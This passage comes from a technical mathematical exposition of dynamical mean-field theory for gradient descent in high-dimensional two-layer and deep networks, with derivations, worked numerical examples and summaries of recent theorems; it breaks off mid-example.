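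In the second equation, $R_F(t,t)$ is the average slope of the pre-gradient and acts on the current weights. The term with $\Theta_*$ pulls the weights towards the hidden direction. The noise $U^t$ comes from having finitely many examples, and the terms with $s<t$ are the memory correction for the weights. The noise is of order $1/\sqrt\delta$ and the memory is of order $1/\delta$, so with unlimited data only the first two terms remain, and together they give gradient descent on the population risk.

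Gradient descent on a given data set has no memory, because the current weights determine the next step. The mean-field equations have memory because they describe a single row of the weight matrix, averaged over the data, and earlier values of that row contain information about the data that its current value lacks.

All the nonlinearity is in the equation for $V$, so the training projections do not stay Gaussian. The equation for $\Theta$ is linear with Gaussian noise, so the weights stay Gaussian if both their initial values and the entries of the hidden direction are Gaussian.

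### Deriving the memory correction

The derivation adds one example to a training run and asks how much the run changes. Take $q=1$ for simplicity. Let $\tilde w^t$ be the weights of a run on $n$ examples, and add a new example $x_0$ with pre-gradient $F_0^s$ at step $s$. The new example changes the weights at that step by $-(\eta/n)\,x_0F_0^s$, a vector of length about $1/\sqrt d$. Such a push is small enough that its later effect is linear. If $P(t,s)$ is the $d\times d$ matrix of responses of the weights at step $t$ to a push at step $s$, then

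$$x_0\cdot w^t\approx x_0\cdot\tilde w^t-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{s<t}x_0^\top P(t,s)\,x_0\;F_0^s .$$

The run that produced $\tilde w^t$ did not use $x_0$, so the first term on the right is the Gaussian $G^t$, whose covariance is the overlap of the weights at different times. In the second term, the diagonal entries of $P$ add up to about $d\,R_\Theta(t,s)$. The off-diagonal entries have random signs and add up to only about $\sqrt d$, which is negligible after division by $n$. Since $d/n=1/\delta$, the diagonal part gives the memory correction. Only the push is treated as small, and $F_0^s$ keeps its full nonlinear dependence on the projections, including the corrections from earlier steps.

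The equation for the weights follows from adding one input coordinate instead. Every example gets an extra entry $x_{i0}$, and the network gets an extra weight $w_0$, whose gradient is $\frac1n\sum_i x_{i0}F_i^t$. If the extra coordinate had no effect on the pre-gradients, this would be a sum of independent terms with random signs, which gives the noise $U^t$. But at each step $s$ so far, the extra weight has shifted the projection of example $i$ by $x_{i0}w_0^s$, which also shifts the pre-gradients. The entry $x_{i0}$ then appears squared in the gradient, and the effects of the shift at step $s$ add up across examples to $R_F(t,s)\,w_0^s$. The term with $\Theta_*$ arises in the same way, because the labels depend on the new coordinate of $\mu_*$.

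### Two steps of phase retrieval

Let a single neuron with output $v^2/2$ learn noiseless labels $v_*^2/2$, starting from a random weight vector of length 1, with $\delta=2$ and $\eta=0.1$. The pre-gradient is $F=v(v^2-v_*^2)/2$. It grows too fast for the theorems below, but it turns every average into a moment of a Gaussian. At the start $V^0=G^0$ and $V_*$ are independent with variance 1, so

$$R_F(0,0)=\mathbb E\,\tfrac12(3V^2-V_*^2)=1,\qquad R_F(0,*)=-\mathbb E\,VV_*=0,\qquad C_F(0,0)=\tfrac14\mathbb E\,V^2(V^2-V_*^2)^2=3 .$$

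The noise $U^0$ has variance $3/2$. After one step,

$$\Theta^1=0.9\,\Theta^0+0.1\,U^0,\qquad C_\Theta(1,1)=0.81+0.015=0.825,$$

$$V^1=G^1-0.05\,F^0=G^1-0.025\,G^0\big((G^0)^2-V_*^2\big).$$

The test and training errors both start at 1. The average of $\frac14\big((G^1)^2-V_*^2\big)^2$ gives a test error of 0.848, and the same average with $V^1$ in place of $G^1$ gives a training error of 0.678. The whole gap comes from the memory correction, which is cubic in the earlier projection. Because of this, the training error depends on moments up to the twelfth, whereas in linear regression the correction was linear and covariances were enough to compute the errors.

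The test error falls because the squared length of the weight vector has shrunk from 1 to 0.825, which makes the wrong predictions smaller. The hidden direction plays no part in this. The labels do not change when $v_*$ changes sign, so $R_F(0,*)$ is zero and the weights remain uncorrelated with $\mu_*$. The same symmetry keeps $R_F(t,*)$ at zero for every fixed number of steps.

The second step shows memory in the weights. The kernels are $R_F(1,1)=0.614$ and $R_F(1,0)=-0.189$, so

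$$\Theta^2=\Theta^1-0.1\,\big(0.614\,\Theta^1-0.189\,\Theta^0\big)+0.1\,U^1 .$$

The update pulls the weights towards zero less strongly than their current value alone would suggest.

### From a physics calculation to a theorem

In *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification*, Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) heuristically derived equations of this type for a classifier whose inputs come from a few Gaussian clusters. They considered stochastic gradient descent with batches that contain a fixed fraction of the data, using a zero-or-one random variable for each example to indicate whether it is in the current batch. If the steps become very small and every step draws a new batch, the sampling noise averages out. As Nishiyama and Imaizumi explain, Mignacco and colleagues therefore also used "persistent" stochastic gradient descent,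 which preserves the noise in continuous time.

Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021) gave the proof for gradient flow in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*. They first divided time into small steps. A change of variables then turns each discrete run into approximate message passing, an algorithm that subtracts a correction at every step so that its iterates stay Gaussian. An earlier theorem, known as state evolution, gives the exact limit of that algorithm. The hardest part was then letting the step size go to zero. For this they showed that the self-consistency conditions define a contraction, a map that brings any two candidate solutions closer together, which also proves that exactly one solution exists. Since the labels depend on $X$, the proof attaches $\mu_*$ to the weight matrix as a fixed extra column, which makes the labels a function of the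 projections.

The theorem needs independent data entries with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, starting weights independent of the data, and a pre-gradient that is Lipschitz with a Lipschitz derivative. The last condition is restrictive. Montanari and Wang assume a loss with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes the squared loss, though they note that it can be included if the labels and the activation function are bounded. The training time must also stay fixed while $n$ and $d$ grow. Celentano and colleagues go beyond fixed times only when the mean-field solution converges exponentially fast, in which case its limit satisfies a small set of equations that don't involve time. For convex losses under suitable conditions, these equations describe the minimizer of the training loss. The paper proves exponential convergence for ridge-regularized convex losses, and for strongly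 convex losses when $\delta>1$. For the non-convex losses of neural networks, it is unknown in general when the dynamics converge exponentially fast.

*Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* gives a more direct proof in discrete time, for Gaussian data and batches of proportional size. The proof conditions on past iterates. Given the products of a Gaussian matrix $X$ with the vectors used so far, the rest of $X$ is still Gaussian and independent of these products. The next product is therefore the sum of a combination of known quantities, which produces the memory, and a new Gaussian part. The method also covers Nesterov acceleration, in which each update uses a combination of earlier iterates.

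### General first-order methods

None of these arguments needs $F$ to be the gradient of anything. They work for any general first-order method, a class that Celentano, Montanari and Wu introduced in 2020. With a symmetric random matrix $A$ of size $N\times N$, such a method has the form

$$z^{(t)}=A\,\mathsf F_t\big(z^{(0)},\dots,z^{(t-1)}\big)+\mathsf G_t\big(z^{(0)},\dots,z^{(t-1)}\big),$$

where $\mathsf F_t$ and $\mathsf G_t$ act on each row separately. A version for rectangular matrices alternates between $X$ and $X^\top$, and gradient descent on a two-layer network is an example of it. So are momentum methods, proximal methods and approximate message passing itself.

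Every method in the class is equivalent to some approximate message passing algorithm followed by a processing step. The equation for $V^t$ gives it as an explicit function of the Gaussian variables $G^0,\dots,G^t$, so an algorithm that produces those variables can compute $V^t$ from them. Physicists had noticed that noisy gradient methods estimate hidden signals less accurately than the best message passing algorithm does. Celentano and colleagues point out that the equivalence explains this, because no gradient method can be more accurate than the best message passing algorithm if each is equivalent to one.

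The results so far concern averages over all rows, not the distribution of weight number 17 over repeated draws of the data. Han (2025), in *Entrywise Dynamics and Universality of General First Order Methods*, proved a result for every coordinate separately, with explicit errors at finite size. It has two parts. If $A$ and $B$ are random matrices with independent, light-tailed entries and matching variances, then for a smooth test function $\psi$

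$$\max_j\Big|\mathbb E\,\psi\big(z_j^{(t)}(A)\big)-\mathbb E\,\psi\big(z_j^{(t)}(B)\big)\Big|\le\frac{(C\log N)^{ct^3}}{\sqrt N}.$$

The entries may therefore have any such distribution, and their variances may differ. The second part bounds the error between the Gaussian case and the mean-field prediction by $(C\log N)^{ct^5}N^{-1/c^t}$. For gradient descent in a linear model with a general, possibly nonconvex loss, this implies that each weight is approximately Gaussian around a shrunken copy of its true value, and a recursion gives the bias and variance.

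The proof replaces the entries of the matrix one at a time and shows that no single entry has much influence on any coordinate. The bounds allow the number of steps $t$ to grow with the size of the problem, but only very slowly. The first is useful only while $t$ is small compared with $(\log N/\log\log N)^{1/3}$, which is about 1.7 for $N$ equal to one million. The second weakens even faster, because its exponent $1/c^t$ shrinks exponentially with $t$. Simulations agree with mean-field predictions over far longer runs, so the bounds are more useful inside other proofs than as estimates of the actual error. Han uses the slow growth in $t$ to show that minimizers of several statistical losses also do not depend on the details of the data distribution.

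### Stochastic gradients with small batches

In practice, batches are a tiny fraction of the data. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, found the limit for this case. Let each step use $B$ random examples, with $B$ much smaller than $n$, and learning rate $\eta/d$. As in full-batch training, using example $x_i$ shifts its own projection by an amount that does not shrink as $d$ grows, here a jump of $-\eta F_i/B$. Over one epoch, which is $n/B$ steps, the number of times that a given example is drawn follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37% of the examples are not used at all. The memory correction becomes a sum over the random times at which the representative example is drawn:

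$$V^t=G^t-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{\text{draws }s\le t}R_\Theta(t,s)\,F^{s-},$$

where $F^{s-}$ is the pre-gradient just before the draw and time runs in epochs. Only the ratio $\eta/B$ matters. The limit is the same for $B=1$ and for batches that grow like $\sqrt n$, but it differs from the limit for batches of proportional size.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi studied stochastic gradient flow, a common approximation to stochastic gradient descent that replaces the random draws with continuous Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They proved that it has a mean-field limit, but for nonlinear models their proof holds only up to a time that scales like $\delta^2B^2/(\eta^2q^2)$. They believe this restriction comes from the proof rather than the dynamics. Fan and Wang removed the time restriction for gradients that grow at most linearly and have bounded first and second derivatives, and they covered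 stochastic gradient descent itself as well as the approximation.

Comparing the two limits tests the approximation. When $\eta/B$ is small, stochastic gradient descent and stochastic gradient flow both reduce to ordinary gradient flow. In linear regression, the two have identical training and test errors even at large learning rates, because those errors depend only on the mean and variance of the number of draws. In nonlinear models, the limits differ. In Fan and Wang's simulations on non-convex losses, stochastic gradient descent reaches local minima whose test error differs from that of the minima found by gradient flow or the Gaussian approximation, and the mean-field equations predict the difference. Results about stochastic gradient flow therefore may not hold for stochastic gradient descent unless the learning rate is small compared with the batch size.

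### A comparison theorem at finite size

*A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning* (Panahi, 2026) derives the mean-field equations without message passing. The weights and projections from all steps of a run, stacked into one long vector, are the only zero of a random function, which is a Gaussian process when the data are Gaussian. The paper extends Gordon's inequality, which statisticians had used to study minimizers of convex losses, to the zeros of such processes. If two Gaussian processes have the same covariance at every point and the same covariance between value and slope, their zeros have the same distribution. Training can therefore be studied through a simpler process in which a few independent Gaussian vectors replace the data matrix.

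The match is exact for any $n$ and $d$, but it holds for a slightly perturbed version of training. One perturbation is extra noise of strength $\epsilon$, which can be made arbitrarily small. The other has size $\sqrt{(1+z^2)/n}$, where $z$ is a real number, so it is never zero at finite $n$. Removing it would require $z=\sqrt{-1}$. Panahi conjectures that the formulas extend to that value but does not prove it.

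As $n$ and $d$ grow, the second perturbation disappears by itself, and a second theorem gives the mean-field limit for a fixed number of steps. The data may come from several Gaussian clusters with different covariances. The theorem assumes that the update functions are Lipschitz, that a mean-field solution exists, and that the relevant averages concentrate around their means. Celentano and colleagues prove existence in their setting, so the advantage of the comparison theorem is mainly at finite size, where the kernels are random, with fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt n$. In a test with $n=d=2{,}000$ and 100,000 simulated runs of a one-neuron classifier, the predicted variance around the mean-field value was close to the measured variance for a smoothed ReLU activation. The method was inaccurate for the exact ReLU, which has a kink. Panahi warns that the mean-field description may fail when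 the number of steps or the width grows in proportion to $n$, because the small corrections then add up.

### Solving the equations on a computer

A solver draws many independent paths of the representative example, for instance $M=100{,}000$, and advances them together. At step $t$ it samples $G^t$ given the earlier values, computes $V^t$ and $F^t$ on every path, and averages over the paths to obtain $C_F$ and $R_F$. The equation for the weights is linear, so the solver can compute $C_\Theta$ and $R_\Theta$ at the next step by matrix algebra, without sampling. The amount of computation does not depend on $n$ or $d$. The averages have sampling errors of order $1/\sqrt M$, which affect all later steps.

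The cost does depend strongly on the number of steps $T$. Storing the kernels takes about $T^2q^2$ numbers. Computing $V$ takes about $MT^2q^2/2$ operations, because each step sums over all earlier ones. The expensive part is $R_F$. Differentiating each path with respect to each earlier noise value involves three time indices and takes about $MT^3q^3/6$ operations. The derivatives can be avoided, since for Gaussian noise

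$$\mathbb E\big[F^tG^{s\top}\big]=\sum_{r\le t}R_F(t,r)\,C_\Theta(r,s)+R_F(t,*)\,C_\Theta(*,s).$$

The correlations on the left are easy to average, and solving a linear system then gives the responses. Panahi's equations for the one-neuron classifier compute the responses this way.

For comparison, a run of gradient descent with one neuron, $d=10{,}000$ and $n=20{,}000$ takes about $4\times10^8$ operations per step, so the total grows linearly with $T$. With $M=100{,}000$ paths and direct differentiation, solving the mean-field equations takes more computation than the run after about 150 steps. With the correlation formula, this happens only after several thousand steps. Gradient flow makes the problem worse, because halving the time step doubles the number of steps and, with direct differentiation, multiplies the computation by eight. Small-batch stochastic gradient descent requires less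 computation, because the representative example changes abruptly only when it is drawn, about once per epoch, and the integrals over time become short sums. Fan and Wang report faster simulations for this reason and have released their code.

The other limit is the width $q$, since every kernel is a $q\times q$ matrix for each pair of times. But if all hidden units have the same output weight and start from independent draws of the same distribution, they are interchangeable. Each matrix then has one value on its diagonal and one value everywhere else, so two numbers describe it at any width.

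## Deep networks: rewriting the gradient in terms of first-layer outputs

The mean-field equations with memory describe a network whose first layer trains while its output weights stay fixed. In a deep network, gradient descent changes every layer at once, and the gradient of each layer depends on the weights of all the others. But only the first weight matrix multiplies the $d$-dimensional inputs. Han and Imaizumi use this to write the gradient of every layer in terms of a few numbers per training example.

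### The network and its step sizes

As before, the labels follow a single-index model, and the depth $L\ge2$ and the width $q$ stay fixed while $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. The network has no bias terms. Every layer trains, and layer $\alpha$ can have its own learning rate $\eta_\alpha$, which stays of order one as $d$ grows. If the starting weights are Gaussian, with variance $1/d$ in the first layer and $1/q$ in the others, a first-layer weight is about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. Its gradient is an average of $n$ terms with mostly random signs, so it is about $1/\sqrt n$, which is comparable. In the deeper layers, both the weights and their gradients are of order one. Learning rates of order one are therefore the natural choice, because a single step moves every layer by a noticeable fraction of its own size.

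The starting weights can be non-Gaussian, or even fixed, as long as they are independent of the data and no first-layer weight is much larger than the rest. The theory requires activation functions with four bounded derivatives. This includes tanh and the logistic function but excludes ReLU, although Han and Imaizumi conjecture that a Lipschitz activation function is enough for their main theorem. Rewriting the gradient requires only first derivatives.

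### Back-propagation in matrix form

Stack the training examples as the rows of $X$. The first-layer outputs, before the activation function, are $H_1=XW_1$, a matrix with $n$ rows and $q$ columns. The later layers follow from

$$H_\alpha=\sigma(H_{\alpha-1})\,W_\alpha,\qquad \alpha=2,\dots,L.$$

No activation follows the last layer, so $H_L$ is the column of the network's $n$ outputs. We write $G_0=X$ and $G_\alpha=\sigma(H_\alpha)$, so that $G_{\alpha-1}$ is the input to layer $\alpha$.

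Now let $D_\alpha$ be $n$ times the derivative of the loss with respect to $H_\alpha$. Row $i$ of this matrix shows how fast half the squared error on example $i$ changes with each output of the layer. At the last layer it is simply the error, $D_L=H_L-y$. For the earlier layers, consider a small change $dH_\alpha$. It changes the next layer by

$$dH_{\alpha+1}=\big(\sigma'(H_\alpha)\odot dH_\alpha\big)W_{\alpha+1},$$

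where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The resulting change in the loss is $1/n$ times the sum of the entries of $D_{\alpha+1}\odot dH_{\alpha+1}$. Moving the weight matrix to the other factor gives

$$D_\alpha=\big(D_{\alpha+1}W_{\alpha+1}^\top\big)\odot\sigma'(H_\alpha).$$

This is back-propagation. The errors pass backwards through the same weights used in the forward pass, and each unit multiplies them by the slope of its activation function.

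One more step gives the gradient. Changing $W_\alpha$ by $dW$ changes $H_\alpha$ by $G_{\alpha-1}\,dW$, so

$$\nabla_{W_\alpha}\mathcal L=\frac1n\,G_{\alpha-1}^\top D_\alpha .$$

The matrix $D_\alpha$ is the pre-gradient at layer $\alpha$. Each example's contribution to the layer's gradient is the product of two vectors, its input to the layer and its pre-gradient there. Gradients factor the same way in other architectures. In *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026), for example, the gradient of the output with respect to a hidden layer is a back-propagated signal times the layer's input, divided by the width and by $\sqrt L$.

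### From the data matrix to two projections

The first layer's gradient, $\frac1nX^\top D_1$, contains the data matrix $X$ both explicitly, as $X^\top$, and inside $D_1$. The factor $D_1$ depends on $X$ only through $XW_1$, which starts the forward pass, and $X\mu_*$, which together with the noise $\xi$ determines the labels $\varphi_*(X\mu_*)+\xi$. Deeper layers also depend on $X$ only through these two products.

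To make this explicit, take one example. Let $u$ be its vector of $q$ first-layer outputs, $w=\mu_*\cdot x$ its projection onto the hidden direction, and $v=(v_2,\dots,v_L)$ the deeper weight matrices. (Here $w$ is a projection, not a weight vector.) The forward map starts from $u$ instead of $x$:

$$h_1=u,\qquad h_\alpha=v_\alpha^\top\sigma(h_{\alpha-1}).$$

The residual map compares the output with the label,

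$$\mathsf R(u,w,v)=h_L-\varphi_*(w)-\xi ,$$

and the back-propagation maps carry an error $z$ from the output back to layer $\alpha$:

$$\mathsf P_L(z)=z,\qquad \mathsf P_\alpha(z)=v_{\alpha+1}\big[\mathsf P_{\alpha+1}(z)\odot\sigma'(h_{\alpha+1})\big].$$

At the last layer the slope $\sigma'$ equals 1. Putting the residual into these maps gives what Han and Imaizumi call the theoretical pre-gradient maps, $\mathsf S$ for the first layer and $\mathsf T_\alpha$ for the deeper ones:

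$$\mathsf S(u,w,v)=\mathsf P_1(\mathsf R)\odot\sigma'(u),\qquad \mathsf T_\alpha(u,w,v)=\mathsf P_\alpha(\mathsf R)\odot\sigma'(h_\alpha).$$

There is a quicker way to think of them. $\mathsf S$ is the derivative of $\frac12\mathsf R^2$ with respect to $u$, and $\mathsf T_\alpha$ is its derivative with respect to $h_\alpha$. Applied to all examples, the maps turn the back-propagation formula into

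$$\nabla_{W_1}\mathcal L=\frac1n\,X^\top\,\mathsf S\big(XW_1,\,X\mu_*,\,W_{2:L}\big),$$

$$\nabla_{W_\alpha}\mathcal L=\frac1n\,\sigma(H_{\alpha-1})^\top\,\mathsf T_\alpha\big(XW_1,\,X\mu_*,\,W_{2:L}\big),\qquad \alpha=2,\dots,L,$$

where $W_{2:L}$ stands for all the weights after the first layer.

These equations are identities that hold at every step for any data matrix, random or not, and for any values of $n$, $d$ and $q$. Approximation enters only when a theory replaces the actual first-layer outputs with random variables.

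The maps also act on each example separately. Row $i$ of $\mathsf S$ depends only on the first-layer outputs of example $i$, its projection $w_i$, its noise $\xi_i$ and the deeper weights, which are the same for all examples. So within a step, changing one example does not change the pre-gradients of the others.

One cannot train a network by evaluating the maps in this form, because the hidden direction, the link function and the noise are unknown. Training needs only the label $y_i$, which combines all three. As in the two-layer proof, the analysis has to separate them because the labels depend on $X$ and the network learns from that dependence. For a multi-index model, $w$ becomes a short vector with one entry per hidden direction, and the identities stay the same.

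Han and Imaizumi give every layer the same width by padding narrower layers with zero weights. With tanh, $\sigma(0)=0$, so gradient descent leaves these weights at zero. With the logistic function, $\sigma(0)=1/2$, so a padded unit outputs a constant $1/2$, and gradient descent changes its outgoing weights unless they are excluded from training. They also pad the outputs and labels to $q$ columns. The link function should then act on the first column only, because $\varphi_*(0)$ may not be zero.

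The saving depends on the first layer having few outputs. In one of the networks that Han and Imaizumi simulated, with $d=600$, $q=10$ and $L=5$, the first layer has 6,000 weights and the other four together have 310. Each example reaches those four layers as 10 numbers instead of 600. They cite the image classifier ResNet-152 in support of fixed width, but its first layer is a convolution, which applies the same small filters across the image. It turns about 150,000 input numbers into about 800,000 outputs, so rewriting the gradient in terms of those outputs would not simplify it.

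### Two layers

With $L=2$ and $q=1$, everything is a single number except the input and the first-layer weight vector. The network computes $v\,\sigma(u)$, and the maps are

$$r=v\,\sigma(u)-\varphi_*(w)-\xi,\qquad \mathsf S=r\,v\,\sigma'(u),\qquad \mathsf T_2=r .$$

The first-layer gradient is the average of $x_i\,r_i\,v\,\sigma'(u_i)$ over the examples, and the gradient for $v$ is the average of $\sigma(u_i)\,r_i$.

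If $v$ does not train, $\mathsf S$ is the pre-gradient $F$ of the earlier two-layer equations. In the phase-retrieval example, $\sigma(u)=u^2/2$, $\varphi_*(w)=w^2/2$ and $v=1$, so $\mathsf S=u(u^2-w^2)/2$. Letting $v$ train as well adds one equation. At the start $u$ and $w$ are independent standard Gaussians, so for large $n$ the gradient for $v$ is close to

$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac{u^2}{2}\cdot\frac{u^2-w^2}{2}\Big]=\frac{3-1}{4}=0.5 .$$

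With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers the output weight $v$ from 1 to about 0.95. The gradient for $v$ is an average over all examples, so its random fluctuations are of order $1/\sqrt n$ and vanish in the limit. The first-layer weights, by contrast, each change by a different random amount.

The slopes of $\mathsf S$ also matter, because their averages determine the response functions:

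$$\frac{\partial\mathsf S}{\partial u}=v^2\sigma'(u)^2+r\,v\,\sigma''(u),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathsf S}{\partial w}=-v\,\sigma'(u)\,\varphi_*'(w).$$

The first slope contains $\sigma''$, the second derivative of the activation function. For ReLU, $\sigma''$ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1. Examples with $u$ close to zero still contribute to the average, so setting $\sigma''$ to zero everywhere gives the wrong answer.

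### Three layers, with numbers

For $L=3$ there is one more hidden layer, with outputs $h_2=v_2^\top\sigma(u)$. The matrix $v_2$ is $q\times q$ and $v_3$ is a column of $q$ numbers. The network's output is $v_3^\top\sigma(h_2)$, and working backwards from the residual gives

$$\mathsf T_3=r,\qquad \mathsf T_2=r\,v_3\odot\sigma'(h_2),\qquad \mathsf S=(v_2\mathsf T_2)\odot\sigma'(u).$$

The product $v_2\mathsf T_2$ mixes the units, so the error at one first-layer unit is a weighted sum of the errors at all the units it feeds.

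Take $q=1$, $\sigma=\tanh$ and $\varphi_*(w)=w^2$, with weights $v_2=2$ and $v_3=0.5$. Suppose that an example has first-layer output $u=0.5$, projection $w=1$ and noise $\xi=0.1$, so its label is 1.1. The forward pass is

$$\sigma(u)=0.462,\qquad h_2=2\times0.462=0.924,\qquad \sigma(h_2)=0.728,\qquad f=0.5\times0.728=0.364 .$$

The residual is $0.364-1.1=-0.736$. For tanh the slope is $1-\tanh^2$, which equals 0.470 at $h_2$ and 0.786 at $u$. The backward pass is therefore

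$$\mathsf T_3=-0.736,\qquad \mathsf T_2=-0.736\times0.5\times0.470=-0.173,\qquad \mathsf S=-0.173\times2\times0.786=-0.272 .$$

Multiplying each pre-gradient by the input to its layer gives what this example contributes to the three gradients, before the division by $n$:

| Layer | Input to the layer | Pre-gradient | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.728 | −0.736 | −0.536 |
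| 2 | 0.462 | −0.173 | −0.080 |
| 1 | $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers | −0.272 | $-0.272\,x$ |

All the contributions are negative, so a step of gradient descent on this example would raise $v_2$, $v_3$ and $u$. This would raise the output, which is too low. To check $\mathsf S$ directly, we can raise $u$ from 0.50 to 0.51. Half the squared error then falls from 0.2709 to 0.2682, a change of −0.0027, which agrees with $0.01\times(-0.272)$.

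The projection $w$ affects only the residual, but changing it can reverse the update. If $w$ were 0 instead of 1, the label would be 0.1 and the residual 0.264, so $\mathsf S$ would be 0.098 and the example would move the first-layer weights the other way. Two examples with identical first-layer outputs can therefore move the weights in opposite directions, and this difference carries the information about $\mu_*$.

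Each extra layer multiplies the back-propagated error by another weight matrix and another set of slopes. Han and Imaizumi bound the size of $\mathsf S$ by a constant times $1+|u|+|\varphi_*(w)|+|\xi|$, and the constant can grow exponentially with $L$. This is not a problem when the depth is fixed, but the bounds are of little use for networks whose depth grows with the data.

### A large matrix and small functions

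The size of the data now enters training through only two matrix products. Rescale the data to $A=X/\sqrt d$ and the first-layer weights to $B^{(t)}=\sqrt d\,W_1^{(t)}$, whose entries are of order one. The first-layer update is then

$$U^{(t)}=A\,B^{(t)},\qquad B^{(t+1)}=B^{(t)}-\frac{\eta_1}{\delta}\,A^\top\,\mathsf S\big(U^{(t)},\,X\mu_*,\,W_{2:L}^{(t)}\big).$$

The deeper weights can be computed from averages of $\sigma(h_{\alpha-1})\,\mathsf T_\alpha^\top$ over the examples. These averages involve $U^{(t)}$ and $X\mu_*$ but no further multiplication by the data matrix. Adding layers makes $\mathsf S$ more complicated, but for each example it still takes only $q+2$ numbers as input and returns $q$.

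As in the two-layer case, each step alternates between multiplying by a large random matrix and applying a low-dimensional function to each row. This is almost a general first-order method, but the deeper weights inside $\mathsf S$ depend on all the examples at once.

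## Deep networks: the recursion that predicts every gradient step

The deeper weights depend on all the training examples, but only through averages. A network of fixed width and depth has a fixed number of these weights, and the random fluctuations of their gradients vanish as $n$ grows, so it should be possible to compute their path in advance. Han and Imaizumi turn this idea into a recursion that describes the deeper layers by deterministic matrices and the first layer by a drift plus Gaussian noise.

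### One round of the recursion

Round $t$ describes the $t$-th gradient step, which starts from the weights after $t-1$ steps. Its main inputs are the predicted deeper weights $V^{(t-1)}$ and the drift $D_{t-1}$, a $d\times q$ matrix equal to $\sqrt d$ times the predictable part of the first-layer weights. There is no noise at the start, so $V^{(0)}$ contains the actual deeper weights and $D_0=\sqrt d\,W_1^{(0)}$.

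The round begins with the first-layer outputs on a representative training example. In the two-layer equations $\Theta$ stood for a row of weights, but Han and Imaizumi use it for these outputs:

$$\Theta^{(t)}=G^{(t)}-\frac{\eta_1}{\delta}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\rho_{t-1,s}\,\mathsf S^{(s)},\qquad \mathsf S^{(s)}=\mathsf S\big(\Theta^{(s)},G_*,V^{(s-1)}\big).$$

Here $\mathsf S$ is the theoretical pre-gradient map of the first layer, and $G_*$, the example's projection onto $\mu_*$, is Gaussian with variance $\lVert\mu_*\rVert^2$. The Gaussian vector $G^{(t)}$ has the distribution of the outputs on a new input. The sum is the memory correction, which contains the example's own pre-gradients from earlier steps, each multiplied by a $q\times q$ matrix $\rho_{t-1,s}$ that measures how much a change to the weights during step $s$ still affects them after step $t-1$.

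The covariances of the Gaussian variables are overlaps between weight vectors:

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(G^{(t)},G^{(s)}\big)=\frac1d D_{t-1}^\top D_{s-1}+\Omega_{t-1,s-1},\qquad \operatorname{Cov}\big(G^{(t)},G_*\big)=\frac1{\sqrt d}D_{t-1}^\top\mu_* .$$

The matrix $\Omega$ is the contribution of the noise in the weights. This noise has no systematic overlap with $\mu_*$, so $\Omega$ does not appear in the second formula.

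Next come the responses of the pre-gradient:

$$\tau_{t,s}=-\eta_1\,\mathbb E\,\frac{\partial\mathsf S^{(t)}}{\partial G^{(s)}},\qquad \iota_t=-\eta_1\,\mathbb E\,\frac{\partial\mathsf S^{(t)}}{\partial G_*}.$$

The $q\times q$ matrix $\tau_{t,s}$ measures how the first-layer update in step $t$ responds to a shift of the outputs in step $s$. For $s=t$ the shift acts mainly through the current outputs, and for $s<t$ it acts only through the memory correction. The vector $\iota_t$ determines how strongly the update pulls the weights towards the hidden direction. Han and Imaizumi write $\delta_t$ for this vector, but here $\delta$ denotes $n/d$. Han and Xu introduced the quantity for models with a single weight vector and call it the information parameter because it measures how much information about $\mu_*$ the step contributes.

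With these responses, a row $b^{(t)}$ of the first-layer weights, multiplied by $\sqrt d$, obeys

$$b^{(t)}=b^{(t-1)}+\sum_{r=1}^{t}\tau_{t,r}\,b^{(r-1)}+\iota_t\,b_*+Z^{(t)},$$

where $b_*$ is $\sqrt d$ times the matching entry of $\mu_*$. The covariance of the Gaussian noise $Z^{(t)}$ is

$$\Sigma_{t,s}=\operatorname{Cov}\big(Z^{(t)},Z^{(s)}\big)=\frac{\eta_1^2}{\delta}\,\mathbb E\big[\mathsf S^{(t)}\mathsf S^{(s)\top}\big].$$

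Apart from the letters, this is the equation for the weights of a two-layer network. Since it is linear, Han and Imaizumi solve it once and for all by separating the noise from the rest. A push during step $s$ reaches the weights in full at first, so $\rho_{s,s}=I$, and later steps change its effect according to

$$\rho_{t,s}=\rho_{t-1,s}+\sum_{r=s+1}^{t}\tau_{t,r}\,\rho_{r-1,s}\qquad(s<t).$$

The noise in the weights after $t$ steps is therefore $\sum_{s\le t}\rho_{t,s}Z^{(s)}$, and its covariance across steps is

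$$\Omega_{t,s}=\sum_{r\le t}\sum_{r'\le s}\rho_{t,r}\,\Sigma_{r,r'}\,\rho_{s,r'}^\top .$$

So $\Sigma$ describes the noise that individual steps add, and $\Omega$ describes the noise that has accumulated. The part without noise is the drift:

$$D_t=D_{t-1}+\sum_{r=1}^{t}D_{r-1}\,\tau_{t,r}^\top+\sqrt d\,\mu_*\,\iota_t^\top .$$

Although $D_t$ has $d$ rows, its columns are always linear combinations of $\mu_*$ and the $q$ starting weight vectors. The recursion therefore depends only on the overlaps among these $q+1$ vectors, or 66 numbers for a width of 10. For a fixed start, $\mu_*$ enters through both its length and its overlap with the starting weights, $W_1^{(0)\top}\mu_*$. For a random start, this overlap vanishes as $d$ grows, so Han and Imaizumi's remark that $\mu_*$ enters only through its length is right in the limit.

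Finally, the round updates the deeper layers:

$$V_\alpha^{(t)}=V_\alpha^{(t-1)}-\eta_\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma(h_{\alpha-1})\,\mathsf T_\alpha^\top\big],\qquad\alpha=2,\dots,L,$$

where $h_{\alpha-1}$ and the pre-gradient $\mathsf T_\alpha$ take the inputs $\Theta^{(t)}$, $G_*$ and $V^{(t-1)}$. This is an ordinary gradient step in which an expectation replaces the average over the training examples. Depth affects the recursion only through the functions $\mathsf S$ and $\mathsf T_\alpha$, so the rest of a round looks the same for two layers as for ten.

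The memory corrections have to be matrices because all the units contribute to the same output. Take two linear units with output weights 1 and 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5. Then

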